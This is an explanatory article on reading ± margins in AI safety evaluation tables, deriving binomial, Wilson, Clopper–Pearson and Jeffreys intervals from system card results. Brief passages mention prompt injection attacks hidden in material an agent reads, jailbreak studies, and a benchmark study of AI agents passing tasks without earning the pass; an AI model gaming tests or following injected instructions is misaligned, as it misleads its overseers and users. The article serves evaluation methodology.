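# Binomial confidence intervals for large-sample rates in AI safety evaluation tables

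## What do the ± figures in a safety evaluation table mean?

A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that shows how far chance may have moved the estimate from the truth. When the estimate is a percentage, such as the share of patients who recover, statisticians can compute a binomial confidence interval from the number of successes and the number of trials. The "margin of error" in an opinion poll is similar, and AI developers now include such margins in their safety reports. Before releasing a language model, a developer sends it a large set of harmful requests, counts how often it avoids helping, and publishes that percentage with the margin after a ± sign.

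These percentages appear in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests and their results. The running example here is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5.1 is for general use, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted users. In the main table of harmful requests, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% (± 0.73%) of the time, compared with 96.34% (± 0.16%) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. Both figures come from the API, which outside developers use to send requests from their own software, without a system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's message). On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, Fable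 5.1 reached 99.53% (± 0.08%).

### From a request to a percentage

Each of these figures is based on a model's responses to prompts, which are test inputs. Anthropic's harmful prompts span 16 policy areas, including illegal substances, disordered eating and targeted violence, and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. One response to one prompt is a run. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a second run of the same prompt can produce a different response. A grader, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, labels each response safe or unsafe. A graded response is a trial. The harmless response rate is the share of trials labeled safe, so 9,634 safe labels in 10,000 trials would give a rate of 96.34%.

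Most of the judgement in this test is in the grading, which Anthropic describes as deliberately conservative. In one scenario, Fable 5.1 declined to give an injection dose that the user had asked for, but described how to make an injection safer. The grader flagged many responses of this kind for their procedural detail, even though they actively discouraged drug use. A more lenient rubric would have reversed some of those labels and raised the 94.67% without any change in the model. Each response is ultimately graded as a one or a zero, and a binomial interval depends only on how many there are of each.

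The same doubt about rubrics has come up with the next generation of models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for the successor to Fable 5.1, refers readers to a new system card for its evaluation methods. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of that card, thezvi notes that results on the safeguard metrics slipped somewhat, but suspects that in many of the failures the model is right and the rubric is wrong.

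For the September figures, Anthropic ran the tests without some of the live product's protections, such as real-time probes and offline monitoring, so the percentages describe the model, with or without a system prompt, rather than the whole service. Some Claude models let the user switch "thinking", a stretch of written reasoning before the answer, on or off. Where both settings exist, Anthropic combines their results. Fable 5.1 always has thinking on. Opus 5 offers both settings on the API, which affects the size of its margin.

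### Standard error, half-width and the 95%

If Anthropic repeated the test on Opus 5 with a new sample of the same kind and size, the share of responses labelled safe would probably differ a little from 96.34%. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in such a rate, and it shrinks as the number of trials grows. The number after the ± sign is the half-width of the confidence interval. For a 95% interval, it is about 1.96 standard errors, because 95% of a bell-shaped distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre.

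If the 0.16 beside Opus 5 is a 95% half-width, the standard error is about 0.08 percentage points and the interval runs from 96.18% to 96.50%. Under the same assumption, Fable 5.1 on the API has a standard error of about 0.37 percentage points and an interval from 93.94% to 95.40%.

The 95% is a property of the procedure. If a thousand teams each drew their own sample in the same way and computed an interval by the same rule, about 950 of the intervals would contain the true rate, meaning the rate that the procedure would give with unlimited data. About 50 would miss it, and no team could tell from its own data whether its interval was one of them.

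The true rate is a fixed number, so under the definition just given, the interval from 96.18% to 96.50% either contains it or does not. Many readers mistakenly take the interval to mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in that range. Assigning a probability to the rate itself requires a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior distribution describing what one believed about the rate before the test. With tens of thousands of independent trials and no strong prior opinion, the two calculations give nearly the same endpoints, so the mistake makes little numerical difference. But it hides a condition, because the 95% holds only if the trials behaved as the formula assumes, and a reader who thinks the rate is 95% certain to be in the interval has no reason to ask whether they did.

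If the test is repeated, the second result will fall inside the first 95% interval only about 83% of the time. Both results have chance error, so the gap between them is typically about 1.4 times as large as the error in either one.

All of this applies only if the repeat uses the same test, and in practice the test often changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, gives the harmless response rate of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, on claude.ai as 98.51% (± 0.14%). The September card gives 99.54% (± 0.07%) for the same model on the same site. Anthropic attributes differences of this sort to routine evaluation updates. The rate rose by 1.03 percentage points in under six weeks, about seven times the larger margin, but neither margin is meant to cover changes to the test.

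### Large and small denominators in one report

The September card also contains much wider margins. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 on the API responded appropriately 60% (± 14%) of the time. The interval runs from 46% to 74%, so the data are consistent with a failure rate anywhere from about a quarter to more than half.

For this test, Anthropic's policy experts specify a simulated user's persona, objectives and tactics, and another model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes the user's messages to fit. The tested model answers turn by turn. A grader then applies a rubric to the whole conversation, which passes only if the model behaved appropriately throughout. Each conversation therefore counts as one trial, however many messages it contains, and the number of trials stays small. Anthropic does not state that number, but a 95% binomial margin of 14 points around 60% corresponds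 to about 50 conversations, whereas the margin of 0.16 points around Opus 5's 96.34% corresponds to roughly 50,000 graded responses. Most of the difference between the two margins comes from the number of trials, and a smaller part from the rates themselves, since outcomes vary more when the rate is near 60% than when it is near 96%.

The same card has a single-turn test on suicide and self-harm, in which the model answers only one message. Fable 5.1 scored 99.30% (± 0.34%) on it. This is the most precise figure on the subject, but it gives almost no information about what happens when a person in distress keeps talking. Single messages are presumably much easier to collect than staged conversations, which would explain the narrower margin.

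### What Anthropic discloses about its margins

Anthropic does not state in either card how many prompts it used for the main table of harmful requests, how many times it ran each one, or how many graded responses make up the denominator. It also omits the confidence level, the formula and the grader's identity. The caption explains the bold type and underlining but not the ± sign. For its methods, the September card refers to the July card, which refers to the Claude Sonnet 5 card. Disclosure is uneven elsewhere in the September card, as a selection of results shows.

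| Test in the September card | Printed result | Range | Number of trials in the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, Opus 5, API | 96.34% (± 0.16%) | 96.18% to 96.50% | Not stated |
| Harmful requests, Fable 5.1, API | 94.67% (± 0.73%) | 93.94% to 95.40% | Not stated |
| Harmful requests, Fable 5.1, claude.ai | 99.53% (± 0.08%) | 99.45% to 99.61% | Not stated |
| Suicide and self-harm conversations, Fable 5.1, API | 60% (± 14%) | 46% to 74% | Not stated |
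| Harmful election requests, Mythos 5.1, API | 99.67% (± 0.66%) | 99.01% to 100.33% | 300 prompts |
| Malicious coding requests, Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | No margin | 61 prompts, 10 runs each |

The missing confidence level matters because some scientific papers print one standard error after the ± sign. If Anthropic did so, the 95% half-width for Opus 5 would be 0.31, not 0.16. The election test provides a way to check. With 300 prompts, a rate of 99.67% means 299 safe responses and one failure. The standard error is then 0.33 percentage points and the usual 95% half-width is about 0.65, almost exactly the printed 0.66. So the margins are very probably 95% half-widths, at least in that table. The upper end of the range is 100.33%, which is impossible for a rate but can result from a formula that adds and subtracts the same amount.

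The election conversations in the July card provide a second check. The card describes twelve scenarios run ten times each, for a total of 120 conversations. Fable 5's result, 88% (± 6%), has the margin one would compute for 120 independent trials. Opus 5's 91% (± 4%) fits 240 trials, the number that pooling the two thinking settings would produce. In the harmful-request table, the margin for Opus 5 likewise implies about twice as many responses as the margins for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic defines the harmless response rate as a share of prompts, which suggests one response to each, but each prompt is apparently counted at least twice for Opus 5.

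Not every card gives a margin. In July, Anthropic reported the single-turn election results without margins, with Opus 5 refusing 0.17% of the benign requests. The September card lists the same result as 0.17% (± 0.33%). In its plain-language summaries for the public, Anthropic (2026) uses the phrase "within the margin of error" instead of a number. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, refused one of 300 legitimate election requests (0.33%), and its predecessor refused none. Anthropic describes this difference as within the margin but doesn't give the margin's size.

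One margin in the main table is hard to reconstruct this way: the ±0.73 on the 94.67% rate for Fable 5.1, the model the card is about. Under the ordinary binomial formula, the margins in the other rows and the margin for Fable 5.1 on claude.ai each imply at least about 26,000 graded responses. With that many responses, a rate of 94.67% should have a margin of about 0.27, whereas 0.73 implies only about 3,600 responses. The difference could be due to a smaller sample, another formula or a misprint, but Anthropic doesn't explain it in the card.

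## How does a large denominator make the interval so narrow?

The ordinary binomial formula calculates a margin from the rate and the number of trials, and both help make the margins in the harmful-request table small. The same formula can be solved for the number of trials that a printed margin implies.

### From one trial to a margin

Score each graded response 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, and suppose that every response has the same probability p of being safe. The average score is then p. The variance of a single trial is its average squared distance from p. A safe response lies 1 − p above the average and occurs with probability p, while an unsafe one lies p below it and occurs with probability 1 − p. So:

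variance of one trial = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Now suppose that the trials are independent, so that knowing the result of one gives no information about any other. The variances of independent quantities add up, which gives the number of safe responses in n trials a variance of np(1 − p). The rate is that number divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n²:

variance of the rate = np(1 − p)/n² = p(1 − p)/n

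The standard error is the square root of this variance, and the 95% half-width is 1.96 standard errors:

half-width = 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

The true p is unknown, so we substitute the observed rate. For Opus 5, with a rate of 0.9634, the standard deviation of one trial is 0.188, or 18.8 percentage points. With 53,000 trials, the square root of n is about 230. Dividing 18.8 by 230 gives a standard error of 0.082 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives the printed 0.16.

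The derivation assumes independence when it adds the variances, and repeated runs of the same prompt can violate that assumption. Using the multiplier 1.96 also requires the observed rate to follow a normal distribution. The central limit theorem guarantees this approximately when n is large enough, but how large n must be depends on p.

### Two ways to a small margin

The table gives the half-width, in percentage points, for four rates and four sample sizes, each sample four times as large as the one before.

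| True rate | 1,000 trials | 4,000 trials | 16,000 trials | 64,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.10 | 1.55 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| 90% | 1.86 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 96.34% | 1.16 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 99.5% | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Because n is under a square root, quadrupling the number of trials only halves the margin, and making the margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many trials. Running that many trials costs a lot when a person has to write or grade every item, but little when one model generates the responses and another labels them.

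Within a column, the margin shrinks from top to bottom even though the number of trials stays the same. The product p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.035 at 96.34% and to 0.005 at 99.5%, because labels vary little when nearly all responses get the same one. The margin for the suicide and self-harm conversations is about 88 times the margin for Opus 5. The difference in the number of trials accounts for a factor of 34, and the difference in rates accounts for a factor of 2.6.

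A margin that is small in percentage points can still be large compared with the failure rate, which is what readers of a safety table usually care about. When failures are rare, the half-width divided by the failure rate is close to 1.96/√k, where k is the number of failures, so it barely depends on the total number of trials. Opus 5's result implies about 1,900 failures, so its margin is only about 4% of its failure rate of 3.66%. With five failures, the margin is 88% of the failure rate, whether they occurred in a thousand trials or a million.

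Anthropic's September card has a case of this kind in its tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides an instruction in material an AI agent will read during a task. When Fable 5.1 was operating a computer through its graphical interface, 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, a rate of 0.07%. The card reports no margin of error. The Wilson formula, explained below, gives a range from 0.02% to 0.26%, so even with 2,800 attempts the upper end is 13 times the lower end.

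### Working back from a margin to a denominator

Solving the half-width formula for n gives:

n = 1.96² p(1 − p)/(half-width)²

For Opus 5, the implied denominator is 3.84 × 0.03526/0.0016², or about 53,000. The table shows the same calculation for other results in the September card. The printed figures are rounded, so each fits a range of denominators.

| Printed result | Implied trials | Range allowed by rounding | Implied failures |
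|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, Opus 5, API: 96.34% (± 0.16%) | 53,000 | 50,000 to 56,000 | 1,900 |
| Harmful requests, Fable 5.1, API: 94.67% (± 0.73%) | 3,600 | 3,600 to 3,700 | 190 |
| Harmful requests, Fable 5.1, claude.ai: 99.53% (± 0.08%) | 28,000 | 25,000 to 32,000 | 130 |
| Suicide and self-harm conversations, Fable 5.1, API: 60% (± 14%) | 47 | 44 to 51 | 19 |
| Refusals of benign requests, Fable 5, API: 0.01% (± 0.01%) | 38,000 | 8,500 to 230,000 | 4 |

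Rounding makes the calculation nearly useless in the last row, but other results help narrow the range in the row above it. Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored 60%, 58% and 54% on those conversations, each with a margin of 14 percentage points. All three rates are multiples of 2%, as they would be with exactly 50 conversations per model, and 50 lies within the range.

These denominators are correct only if the margin is a simple 95% binomial one. If the 0.16 were a single standard error, Opus 5's result would imply about 14,000 trials, and if it were a 99% half-width, about 91,000. If the margin allowed for dependence between trials, the true denominator could also be larger than the one inferred here. This is one possible explanation for the odd margin of Fable 5.1 on the API, since 28,000 responses could produce a margin of 0.73 if the standard error were 2.8 times the binomial one.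 But the neighbouring rows should then show a similar widening, and they don't.

The election test, which already pointed to 95% half-widths, also helps identify the exact formula. The standard formula gives half-widths of 0.652 for one failure in 300 and 0.921 for two, which round to 0.65 and 0.92, but the card lists 0.66 and 0.93. A variant of the formula matches both. It divides by n − 1 instead of n and, because the variance is itself an estimate, replaces 1.96 with a slightly larger number from Student's t distribution. For 300 prompts that number is 1.968, which gives half-widths of 0.656 and 0.926. Anthropic may well have used this version throughout. With tens of thousands of trials the two formulas give practically the same results, so the denominators inferred above still hold. The t version has the same weakness near 0% and 100%.

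### Where the symmetric formula breaks down

Statisticians call the simple interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, the Wald interval. Because it is symmetric around the observed rate, it can extend above 100%, as the election range did. The intervals for Fable 5.1's harmless response rates in the child safety test also extend above 100%, at 99.90% (± 0.15%) on the API and 99.98% (± 0.05%) on claude.ai.

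A 95% Wald interval extends above 100% whenever there are one, two or three failures in at least 14 trials, and never when there are four or more. The interval around 99.90% does extend above 100%, so if the margins are simple binomial ones, that rate comes from at most three failures.

At zero failures, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the test had proved that the model never fails. In the September card, results of exactly 0% or 100% have no margin. For example, Fable 5.1's refusal rate on benign API requests is listed as "0%", in the same column as Opus 5's 0.09% (± 0.02%). Omitting the margin is better than printing ± 0%, but it leaves the best scores in a table with no stated uncertainty.

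The problem comes from using the observed rate to compute the standard error. If a model happens to fail less often than its true rate, the estimated standard error is also too small, so the interval is narrowest when the observed rate is furthest below the true rate. Three other intervals address this in different ways. Suppose a model fails 5 times in 10,000 trials, an observed failure rate of 0.05%.

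The Wald standard error is √(0.0005 × 0.9995/10,000), or 0.0224 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.044 percentage points, so the interval around the 0.05% rate runs from 0.006% to 0.094%.

Edwin Wilson proposed a better method in 1927. For each candidate value of the true failure rate p, compute the standard error that this value would produce, and keep the candidate if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. The limits of the interval are the values of p at which the distance is exactly 1.96 standard errors. Writing p̂ for the observed rate and z for 1.96, one squares both sides to remove the root:

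(p̂ − p)² = z² p(1 − p)/n

This is a quadratic equation in p:

(n + z²)p² − (2np̂ + z²)p + np̂² = 0

With k = np̂ failures, its two solutions are:

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z√n/(n + z²)) √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

For 5 failures in 10,000 trials, the limits are 0.021% and 0.117%. The limits cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%. The centre of the interval is 0.069% rather than the observed 0.05%, as if about two failures and two successes had been added to the data. Alan Agresti and Brent Coull later turned this adjustment into a shortcut that adds exactly two of each and then applies the Wald formula. Here that gives 7 failures in 10,004 trials and an interval from 0.018% to 0.122%.

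Clopper and Pearson's interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. The upper limit is the failure rate at which five or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which five or more would occur 2.5% of the time. Solving the two equations by computer gives a lower limit of 0.016% and an upper limit of 0.117%. This interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is often wider than necessary.

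The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. Its prior distribution for the failure rate is Beta(½, ½), which is symmetric and carries about as much weight as a single trial. After k failures in n trials, the updated distribution is Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½). The interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end, and here it runs from 0.019% to 0.110%. When k is zero, the lower limit is set at 0%.

| Interval | 5 failures in 10,000 | No failures in 10,000 |
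|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.006% to 0.094% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0.021% to 0.117% | 0% to 0.038% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.016% to 0.117% | 0% to 0.037% |
| Jeffreys | 0.019% to 0.110% | 0% to 0.025% |

The last three intervals agree fairly well on five failures. The Wald interval is only slightly narrower, but it is too low, which is the wrong direction to err in a safety test. It includes a true failure rate of 0.01%, at which five or more failures would occur less than once in 250 tests, but excludes a rate of 0.1%, at which five or fewer would occur about once in 15.

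With many failures, the choice of formula has little effect on the interval. For 1,940 failures in 53,000 trials, roughly Opus 5's result, the Wald and Wilson limits differ by about 0.003 percentage points. Switching to a better formula would not change the printed 96.34% (± 0.16%).

### When nothing goes wrong

For a result with no failures there is a shortcut that needs no software. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n safe responses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate reasonably consistent with a perfect score is the one that makes this probability 5%:

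(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 10,000 trials, the rule gives 0.03%, which is lower than the Clopper–Pearson limit of 0.037% because the rule puts the whole 5% in one tail, while the Clopper–Pearson interval puts 2.5% in each.

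On the 300 harmful election prompts, the September card gives Opus 5 a harmless response rate of 100%, with no margin. This makes the result look more certain than it is, because by the rule of three the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Mythos 5.1 failed once, and its printed range goes down to 99.01%, but its Clopper–Pearson interval goes down to 98.2%.

Several of the card's prompt injection results include no successful attacks. In two coding tests, safety classifiers passed many of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, and Anthropic counted the rest separately. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests in the first test and 2,826 in the second, which used a stronger attacker. No attack succeeded in either set, so the upper limits are 0.8% and 0.11%. In a browser test with all safeguards on, no attack succeeded in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. The upper limit is 0.27%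 if each of the 1,100 attempts counts as a trial, or 2.7% if each scenario does. Which limit is appropriate depends on how independent the ten attempts at each scenario are.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, builds on a bound that Hanley and Lippman-Hand published for medicine in 1983 to calculate how much an AI safety test with no failures can show. If a model fails 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 trials to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. The rule of three rounds this to 300. Kaur also calculates how well a result with no failures distinguishes between two failure rates, one twice the other. With 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, such a result is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it is only weak evidence for the lower rate.

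Detecting rarer failures soon requires an impractical number of trials. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 trials without a failure cannot halve the odds of the worse hypothesis if its failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The calculation assumes roughly independent trials and a fixed scoring rule. A stricter grader that counts borderline responses as failures raises the rate the test is trying to detect, which can make the test informative when running enough prompts would be impractical.

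### How often a 95% interval contains the true rate

A formula's coverage is the share of its intervals that contain the true rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, computed the Wald interval's coverage exactly and found that it is erratic, even in large samples. With a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs slowly as the number of trials grows, reaching 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. It recovers to 94.8% at 953 trials and falls to 85.2% at 954.

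Because failures come in whole numbers, one extra trial can make the Wald interval miss the true rate much more often. With one failure in 591 trials, the interval ends at 0.5006% and includes the true failure rate of 0.5%. With one failure in 592 trials, it ends at 0.4997% and misses. About 15% of such tests have exactly one failure, so the extra trial raises the share of intervals that miss by about 15 percentage points. Nearly all the misses at 592 trials come from tests with zero or one failure, where the whole interval lies below the true failure rate. If a model's true harmless response rate were 99.5%, about one in five of these tests would therefore give an interval that makes the model look safer than it is.

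Textbooks often allow the Wald interval when the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues found such conditions in a sample of 11 popular texts and showed that these conditions are inadequate even as the number of trials approaches infinity. If we know only that at least 5 failures are expected, the Wald interval's coverage can be as low as 87.0%, however large n is. With at least 10 expected failures, it can be as low as 90.5%. For the Wilson interval, these minimums are 93.6% and 93.8%. A larger test helps only to the extent that it produces more failures, which is hard to achieve with a model that seldom fails.

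The same problem appears in tests of language models. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for the central limit theorem), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated such tests with known success rates. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in all. They then counted how often the intervals from several methods contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data thousands of times, also fell short. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval came close to the target even in the smallest datasets.

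Bowyer and colleagues also plotted intervals for real models on a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. Some of the Wald intervals had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests and accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of examples. They decline to name a sample size above which the approximation is safe.

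That caution is justified for safety tests in particular. The true rates in the simulation were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so most of the simulated models had many successes and many failures. Safety rates cluster near 100%, where an interval from 592 trials can perform worse than one from 100 trials did in the simulation. Bowyer and colleagues add that a large benchmark often consists of small sub-tests, each of which needs its own interval. The September card has this structure too. Its overall rate is based on thousands of responses, but the results for a single risk area may depend on a handful of failures.

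Recent work mostly agrees with the older findings. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), for example, reports Wald coverage below 95% throughout and Clopper–Pearson coverage almost always above it. Wilson coverage was usually within 2.5 points of the target, and its lowest value was 89%, for 11 trials and a true rate of 95%. The paper prefers the Agresti–Coull version but considers all the alternatives to the Wald interval reasonable. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for up to 40 trials and Agresti–Coull above that, mainly because it is simpler. They call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative", though a regulator who wants guaranteed 95% coverage might accept the extra width.

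Some AI researchers have already switched from the Wald formula to the Wilson formula. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which measures how often AI agents pass benchmark tasks without earning the pass, uses Wilson intervals because its groups of tasks are small and many of the rates are close to zero. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), uses them because attack success rates are often close to 0% or 100%. The study's denominator is 5,000, from 1,000 prompts run with five random seeds each. The Wilson formula keeps the limits between 0% and 100%, but like the Wald formula it uses only the number of successes and the number of trials, so it would give the same interval for 5,000 different prompts run once each.

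## Is the interval about these prompts or about requests in general?

Testers who run 1,000 prompts five times each learn more about how the model responds to each prompt than testers who run 5,000 prompts once each, but they cover only a fifth as many prompts. Which group can report the narrower margin of error depends on whether the percentage estimates the rate on those particular prompts or on requests in general.

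### Two rates behind one percentage

Suppose each prompt has its own chance of getting a safe response, which a tester can only estimate from a finite number of runs. The fixed-set rate is the average of these chances over the prompts in the test. The general rate is the average over a wider population of prompts, from which the test prompts are treated as a random sample. The observed percentage is the natural estimate of both rates, but they need different margins of error. Random variation between runs affects both estimates, while random variation in which prompts were chosen affects only the estimate of the general rate.

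A developer who reruns the same test after every round of training to check that nothing has got worse needs the fixed-set rate. So does anyone whose prompts form a complete list, such as one request for each substance on an official schedule of chemical weapons. People deciding whether to release a model to the public need the general rate, because they have no special interest in the particular prompts tested.

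Papers on how to analyse AI tests often take the general rate as the target. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) defines the target as performance on tasks similar to those in a benchmark, and treats the benchmark score as an estimate of it. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) assumes that test questions are drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. Miller works at Anthropic, and his recommended standard error divides by n − 1, as the margins in Anthropic's election test appear to. This hints that Anthropic's margins are meant for the general rate, but the company doesn't mention either rate in the September card.

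### Chance error from runs and from prompts

Let pᵢ be the chance of a safe response to prompt i, and p the general rate, which is the average of pᵢ over the population. One run of prompt i is a single trial with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The within-prompt variance, W, is the average of this variance over the prompts. It is zero if the result for a given prompt never changes between runs, and largest if safe and unsafe responses are equally likely for every prompt. The between-prompt variance, B, is the average squared difference between pᵢ and p.

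Now take N prompts with R independent runs each. Averaging over R runs divides the run-to-run variance of each prompt by R, and averaging over N prompts divides the result by N. If the prompts are fixed, nothing else varies:

variance for the fixed-set rate = W/(NR)

If the prompts are a random draw, each prompt's average varies for a second reason, because another draw would have brought in a prompt with a different pᵢ. This adds B to the variance of each prompt before the division by N:

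variance for the general rate = (B + W/R)/N

Extra runs shrink only the W term, so testers who want a smaller B term have to add prompts. *Beyond the Singular* (2025), a paper on running benchmark questions several times, gives the same formula for the general rate but writes the within-prompt variance as p − p² − B.

### One run per prompt

A binomial interval includes the differences between prompts when each prompt is drawn independently and run once, even though the formula contains only the rate and the number of trials. When R is 1, the variance for the general rate is (B + W)/N, and B + W equals the rate times one minus the rate, which is the variance the binomial formula uses for a single trial.

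The within-prompt variance is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which equals the average of pᵢ minus the average of pᵢ². The average of pᵢ is p. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so the average of pᵢ² is B + p². Therefore:

W = p − (B + p²) = p(1 − p) − B

B + W = p(1 − p)

variance for the general rate with one run each = p(1 − p)/N

This is the ordinary binomial variance, and it includes both prompt sampling and run noise. The result can also be reached without algebra. Drawing a prompt at random and running it once is a single trial with overall probability p of a safe response. Each trial is independent and has the same p, so the number of safe responses follows the binomial distribution exactly, however much the prompts differ. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals therefore keep their usual coverage of the general rate.

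The same interval is too wide for the fixed-set rate, because the interval's variance includes B/N, the term for sampling prompts, and the fixed-set rate describes only the prompts in the set.

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts. The model always answers 900 of them safely, and answers each of the other 100 safely half the time, so its rate is 95%. Suppose also that the wider population has the same nine-to-one mix. Only the 100 uncertain prompts contribute to the within-prompt variance, which is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. The between-prompt variance is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.45² = 0.0225. The sum is 0.0475, which equals 0.95 × 0.05.

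With one run per prompt, the 95% margin for the general rate is 1.96√(0.0475/1,000), or ±1.35 percentage points. The margin for the fixed-set rate is 1.96√(0.025/1,000), or ±0.98 points. An interval of ±1.35 points would contain the fixed-set rate about 99.3% of the time instead of 95%.

Other models could reach 95% on the same test in quite different ways.

| Behaviour on 1,000 prompts | Within-prompt variance | Between-prompt variance | Margin, general rate | Margin, fixed-set rate |
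|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe 95% of the time on every prompt | 0.0475 | 0 | ± 1.35 | ± 1.35 |
| Always safe on 900, safe half the time on 100 | 0.0250 | 0.0225 | ± 1.35 | ± 0.98 |
| Always safe on 950, never safe on 50 | 0 | 0.0475 | ± 1.35 | ± 0 |

In the last row, repeating the test on the same prompts would give 95% every time. That model's developer would want to look at the 50 prompts that failed, whereas the first model's developer would find nothing special about its failed prompts. A single run per prompt cannot distinguish the three cases, since each produces about 950 safe labels and 50 unsafe ones. So the data that justify ± 1.35 for the general rate are not enough to calculate the margin for the fixed-set rate.

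Running every prompt a second time would provide an estimate of W. Two runs of prompt i disagree with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the estimate is half the share of prompts on which the runs disagree. In the middle row, the two runs would disagree on about 50 of the 1,000 prompts, which gives an estimate of 0.025.

Running each prompt more times narrows the fixed-set margin much more than the general one. In the same row, twenty runs per prompt would cut the fixed-set margin to 0.22 points but the general margin only to 0.96, and no number of runs could bring the general margin below 0.93. Extra runs help the general rate more in a case Miller works out, where the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so W is twice B. Compared with one run per question, two runs reduce the variance for the general rate by a third and four reduce it by half, but the reduction can never exceed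 two-thirds.

Miller advises against removing run noise by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its text, to zero. In the evenly spread case, if each answer is a single word, the model would always give the more likely answer to each question. W would fall to zero, but B would triple from 1/12 to 1/4, leaving the total the same as for one run. The rate itself can also change, though the test was supposed to measure the model at its normal setting. If the chances are spread between one-third and one, the rate rises from 67% to 75%.

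### Interval widths in NIST AI 800-3

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on this distinction, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all potential questions similar to them "generalized accuracy". It uses data from 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). None of these is a safety test, but the statistics are the same for any response that a grader marks as one or zero.

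NIST's summary, *New Report*, compares interval widths on GPQA-Diamond. The simplest method uses the ordinary standard error of the average score. For benchmark accuracy, its intervals were much wider than those from a method designed for that quantity, although the estimates were similar. For generalized accuracy, its intervals were valid but still the widest. More trials per question narrowed them. A mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability, narrowed them further but required extra assumptions.

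One would expect this from the formulas above, because the simple method includes B, which is needed for generalized accuracy but not for benchmark accuracy. The choice of accuracy can also affect conclusions, because two models may differ significantly on the fixed set of questions but not on the population the questions were drawn from.

NIST gives a real example of similar rates with different variances. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and the other with logical statements to judge as valid or invalid. Compared with the logic task, the models were more consistent on each table question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. If a single model had this pattern, one run per question would give both tasks about the same binomial margin, but the margin for the fixed set of questions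 would be narrower for the table task.

NIST lets evaluators choose the rate, provided they state which one. It considers generalized accuracy reasonable when evaluators treat the questions as representative of a larger set, as they often do.

### Clark's objection to fixed words

Psychologists had a similar argument in 1973, when the psycholinguist Herbert Clark described what he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers would test a group of people on a limited set of words or sentences and calculate whether the result was likely to hold for other people, but not whether it was likely to hold for other words. They still drew conclusions about language in general. In statistical terms, they treated the words as a fixed factor, meaning that those particular words were the object of study, when the words were meant to represent many others. Clark thought nearly everyone in the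 field had made this mistake.

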